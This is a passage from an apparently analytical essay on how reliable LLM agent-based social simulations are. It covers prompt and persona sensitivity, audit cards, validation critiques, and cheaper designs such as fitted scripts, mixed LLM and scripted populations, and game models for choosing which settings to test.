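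The second experiment simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Over 15 rounds, agents could post, repost, reply or stay silent. Ye and colleagues measured how much agents interacted with others who shared their views. One measure was assortativity, which is higher when like-minded agents interact more.

Two of the settings they varied resemble ones that a platform might control, namely how many posts an agent sees and how likely it is to be active in each round. Showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five raised assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277. Changing how often agents were active had no significant effect.

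*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), by the same researchers, reported the opposite for the same LLM a few months later. The number of posts changed GPT-5.2's assortativity by only 0.001, while the activity setting changed it by 0.068, a highly significant effect. Both papers describe 100 agents, 15 rounds and 30 runs per condition. Even the ranking of two effects can therefore change from one study to the next, so a single estimate of D deserves some suspicion.

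The later paper also compared personas written in prose with personas written as bullet points. With the two formats, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7 per cent of the time but aimed it at the same agent only 55.1 per cent. Assortativity was 0.194 lower with prose, a difference nearly three times the effect of the activity setting.

But a large effect of wording does not necessarily bias an estimate of D. If prose lowers the outcome by the same amount with the lever off and on, subtracting one outcome from the other cancels the change. The wording biases the estimate only if it alters the effect of the lever. Ye and colleagues changed one feature at a time, so their experiments do not show how often this happens. To find out, a researcher has to run every prompt with the lever both off and on.

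Running the same prompt more times can't replace testing more prompts. Suppose a researcher runs five prompts thousands of times each, and the resulting five values of D have a standard deviation of 15 points. The average D would still have a margin of error of about 19 points as an estimate for prompts of that kind.

The scripts need to be varied too. In the docking study, a seemingly trivial change to the order of moves nearly halved the number of cultures. If a researcher compares several prompts with only one arbitrary script, D may reflect the choice of script more than the behavior of LLM agents.

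Ye and colleagues propose an audit card to keep such testing manageable. The researcher states a claim, lists the changes under which it should still hold, decides in advance how to judge whether it does, reports the results and limits the claim to what they support. Some changes affect what is being studied, while others affect only how the simulation is implemented. For example, giving agents modestly more like-minded neighbours at the start raised the share of like-minded interactions from 46 to 54 per cent. This is a finding about networks, but a similar rise caused by bullet points in the prompt would be a fault in the simulation. Ye and colleagues accept that a full audit would be too expensive for most studies, and suggest fewer checks for exploratory work than for policy advice.

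### Is an LLM simulation a good enough standard?

Using D to test a script assumes that the LLM runs are worth predicting, because D treats them as the truth that the script has to match. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies with LLM agents and found that many relied only on subjective judgements of believability. Even the most rigorous checks did not show that the simulations were accurate enough for their purpose. The journal version of the review is titled *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025).

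They think LLMs may make the old problems of agent-based models worse. Rule-based models already had so many adjustable assumptions that modellers could fit them to almost any data. An LLM also brings stereotypes of the groups it imitates, and it may repeat what it knows about past events instead of simulating them. One of the studies they reviewed reproduced the tendency of Reddit users to follow earlier votes on a comment, but the LLM agents followed those votes more than people did.

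Wu and colleagues want researchers to limit their claims rather than give up LLM simulations. They argue that a simulation can reveal a group pattern without imitating each person accurately, as Schelling's model did without reproducing any actual city. If the agents vary less than people, they say, researchers should report this and claim only broad group patterns. Their reply is reasonable for studies that explore possible explanations, but they concede most of the criticism of studies that forecast the size of a policy's effect on people.

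If the aim is to predict LLM agents, it doesn't matter that they differ from people, for example by herding more. A researcher can then run the same agents they want to predict, which is rarely possible with a human population. The accuracy of the prediction depends on whether the simulated agents have the same LLM, system prompt, tools and memory as the ones companies will use. A test on GPT-5.2 without that setup might predict a commercial agent built on GPT-5.2 quite badly, since a change of format can alter behavior a lot.

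### Cheaper ways to test

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes how much behaviour to leave to LLMs, and how much to code as rules, as a central design question. AgentTorch, a framework from 2024, simulated 8.4 million residents of New York during the COVID-19 pandemic by having an LLM decide for types of resident instead of for each individual. This saves a great deal of computing, but residents of the same type can differ only in ways that the program allows.

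Zhang and colleagues used a similar method for Chicago, with 241 household types and 19,235 agents representing 2.65 million residents. One run still took about 275,000 LLM calls, so the 728 LLM runs in the example would take about 200 million. Sharing decisions allows more agents per run, but the precision of the estimate of D depends on the number of runs, so a small population with many repeats is usually better for testing transfer.

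Three other designs reduce the number of LLM calls. A researcher can fit a script to LLM behaviour, use LLMs for only part of the population, or use a game with coded payoffs to find the settings most worth testing.

#### Fitting a script and testing it on a new setting

A script fitted to LLM agents is useful only if it predicts results that were not used to fit it. In the sustainability game, scripts that closely matched the LLM runs still failed to predict what happened when agents could declare their plans. The intervention must also vary in the fitting data, because a script fitted only to boats that never faced a fine contains no information about how boats respond to fines.

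Suppose that 30 per cent of LLM boats exceed their quota without a fine and 22 per cent do so with a fine of 2 (all figures here are invented). A researcher fits a logistic curve to these two results, and it predicts that 11 per cent will exceed their quota with a fine of 6. The researcher records this prediction before running the LLM boats with a fine of 6. If the result is close to 11 per cent, the boats probably respond to the amount, and the script can stand in for them when testing other fines in that range. If it stays at 22 per cent, they may be reacting only to the word "fine".

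This design needs few LLM runs and produces a prediction that can clearly fail. However, the researcher would have to refit the script whenever the prompt or LLM changes.

#### Mixing LLM and scripted agents

Zhang and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Mou and colleagues, which simulated 1,000 real Twitter users during MeToo, Black Lives Matter and the dispute over *Roe v. Wade*. LLMs decided what 300 active and influential users would post, and the other 700 followed one of five standard rules for how opinions change. The simulation covered a week in steps of 12 hours.

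Mixed populations followed the real opinion trend more closely than fully scripted ones in all 15 comparisons, which covered five rules for each of three movements. For MeToo, the best mixed version had a correlation of 0.72 with the real trend, compared with 0.48 for the best scripted version. For *Roe v. Wade*, the two were closer, at 0.76 for the best mixed version and 0.73 for the best scripted one, and one mixed version reached only 0.43, so the choice of rule could matter more than adding LLMs.

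The target in these results was the opinions of real people, so they do not show whether a script predicts LLM agents. It is also unclear how much the LLMs' judgement contributed. The LLMs matched the real users' stance (support, neutral or oppose) 90 to 97 per cent of the time, but their F1 scores, which penalise a model for missing the rarer stances, were only 0.34 to 0.37. If these scores are averages over the three stances, a program that always guessed the most common stance would have scored about 0.33. Perhaps 300 scripted users who never changed their minds would have improved the trend as much, but Zhang and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

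A mixed population could still test transfer without running many LLM agents. A researcher could make 10 per cent of the agents LLM agents, then 30 per cent, and see whether the lever's effect changes. But extrapolating to a population made up entirely of LLM agents would be risky, because the behaviour of a few LLM agents among scripts can understate or overstate what a whole group of them would do. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the LLM users influenced the scripted users but were not influenced by them, so the study would have missed any reaction to the crowd. Ye and colleagues found that changing the persona format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against four scripted opponents, but by 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. For DeepSeek, the shift was smaller between LLM agents than against scripts.

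#### Using coded payoffs to choose the settings

A game model can show which settings of a lever are worth testing with LLM runs. *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2026) simulated nine farming households along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. Each year for 100 years, the households decided how many fields to irrigate. Water they took upstream did not reach the farms and fish downstream.

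In one version, experts coded each farmer's payoff, including a tax that rose with irrigation, and a program calculated the Nash equilibrium between neighbours. Without the tax, the poorest household ended 246 in debt. With a moderate tax, it ended with savings of 4,042, and all the households could both farm and fish.

In another version, LLMs played the farmers, and prompts told them to be selfish, balanced or altruistic. Even with altruistic prompts, the poorest household ended with a debt of 970 to 2,250, depending on the LLM. Shi and colleagues conclude that prompts influence behaviour less effectively than coded payoffs do. They also report that, with one exception, altruistic and balanced prompts left the poorest household better off than selfish ones. Their figures support this in nine of 12 comparisons across the two versions that used LLM farmers.

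The comparison between prompts and payoffs changes both the intervention and the kind of agent. In the version with the tax, the program that calculated the equilibrium, rather than an LLM, decided how much to irrigate. In terms of the crossed design, the study has rational agents with and without the tax, but LLM agents only without it, so it can't show whether the tax would have saved the LLM farmers' fishery.

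To fill that cell, a researcher could first use the equilibrium program to try hundreds of tax rates and find the lowest one at which the rational farmers leave enough water for everyone. They could then run LLM farmers at only three rates: zero, just below that threshold and just above it. If the LLM farmers respond to their payoffs in the same way, most of the change in their water use should occur between the two higher rates. If they cut back just as much at the rate below the threshold, they are responding to something other than the calculation in the model, and the model's threshold is unlikely to hold for them.
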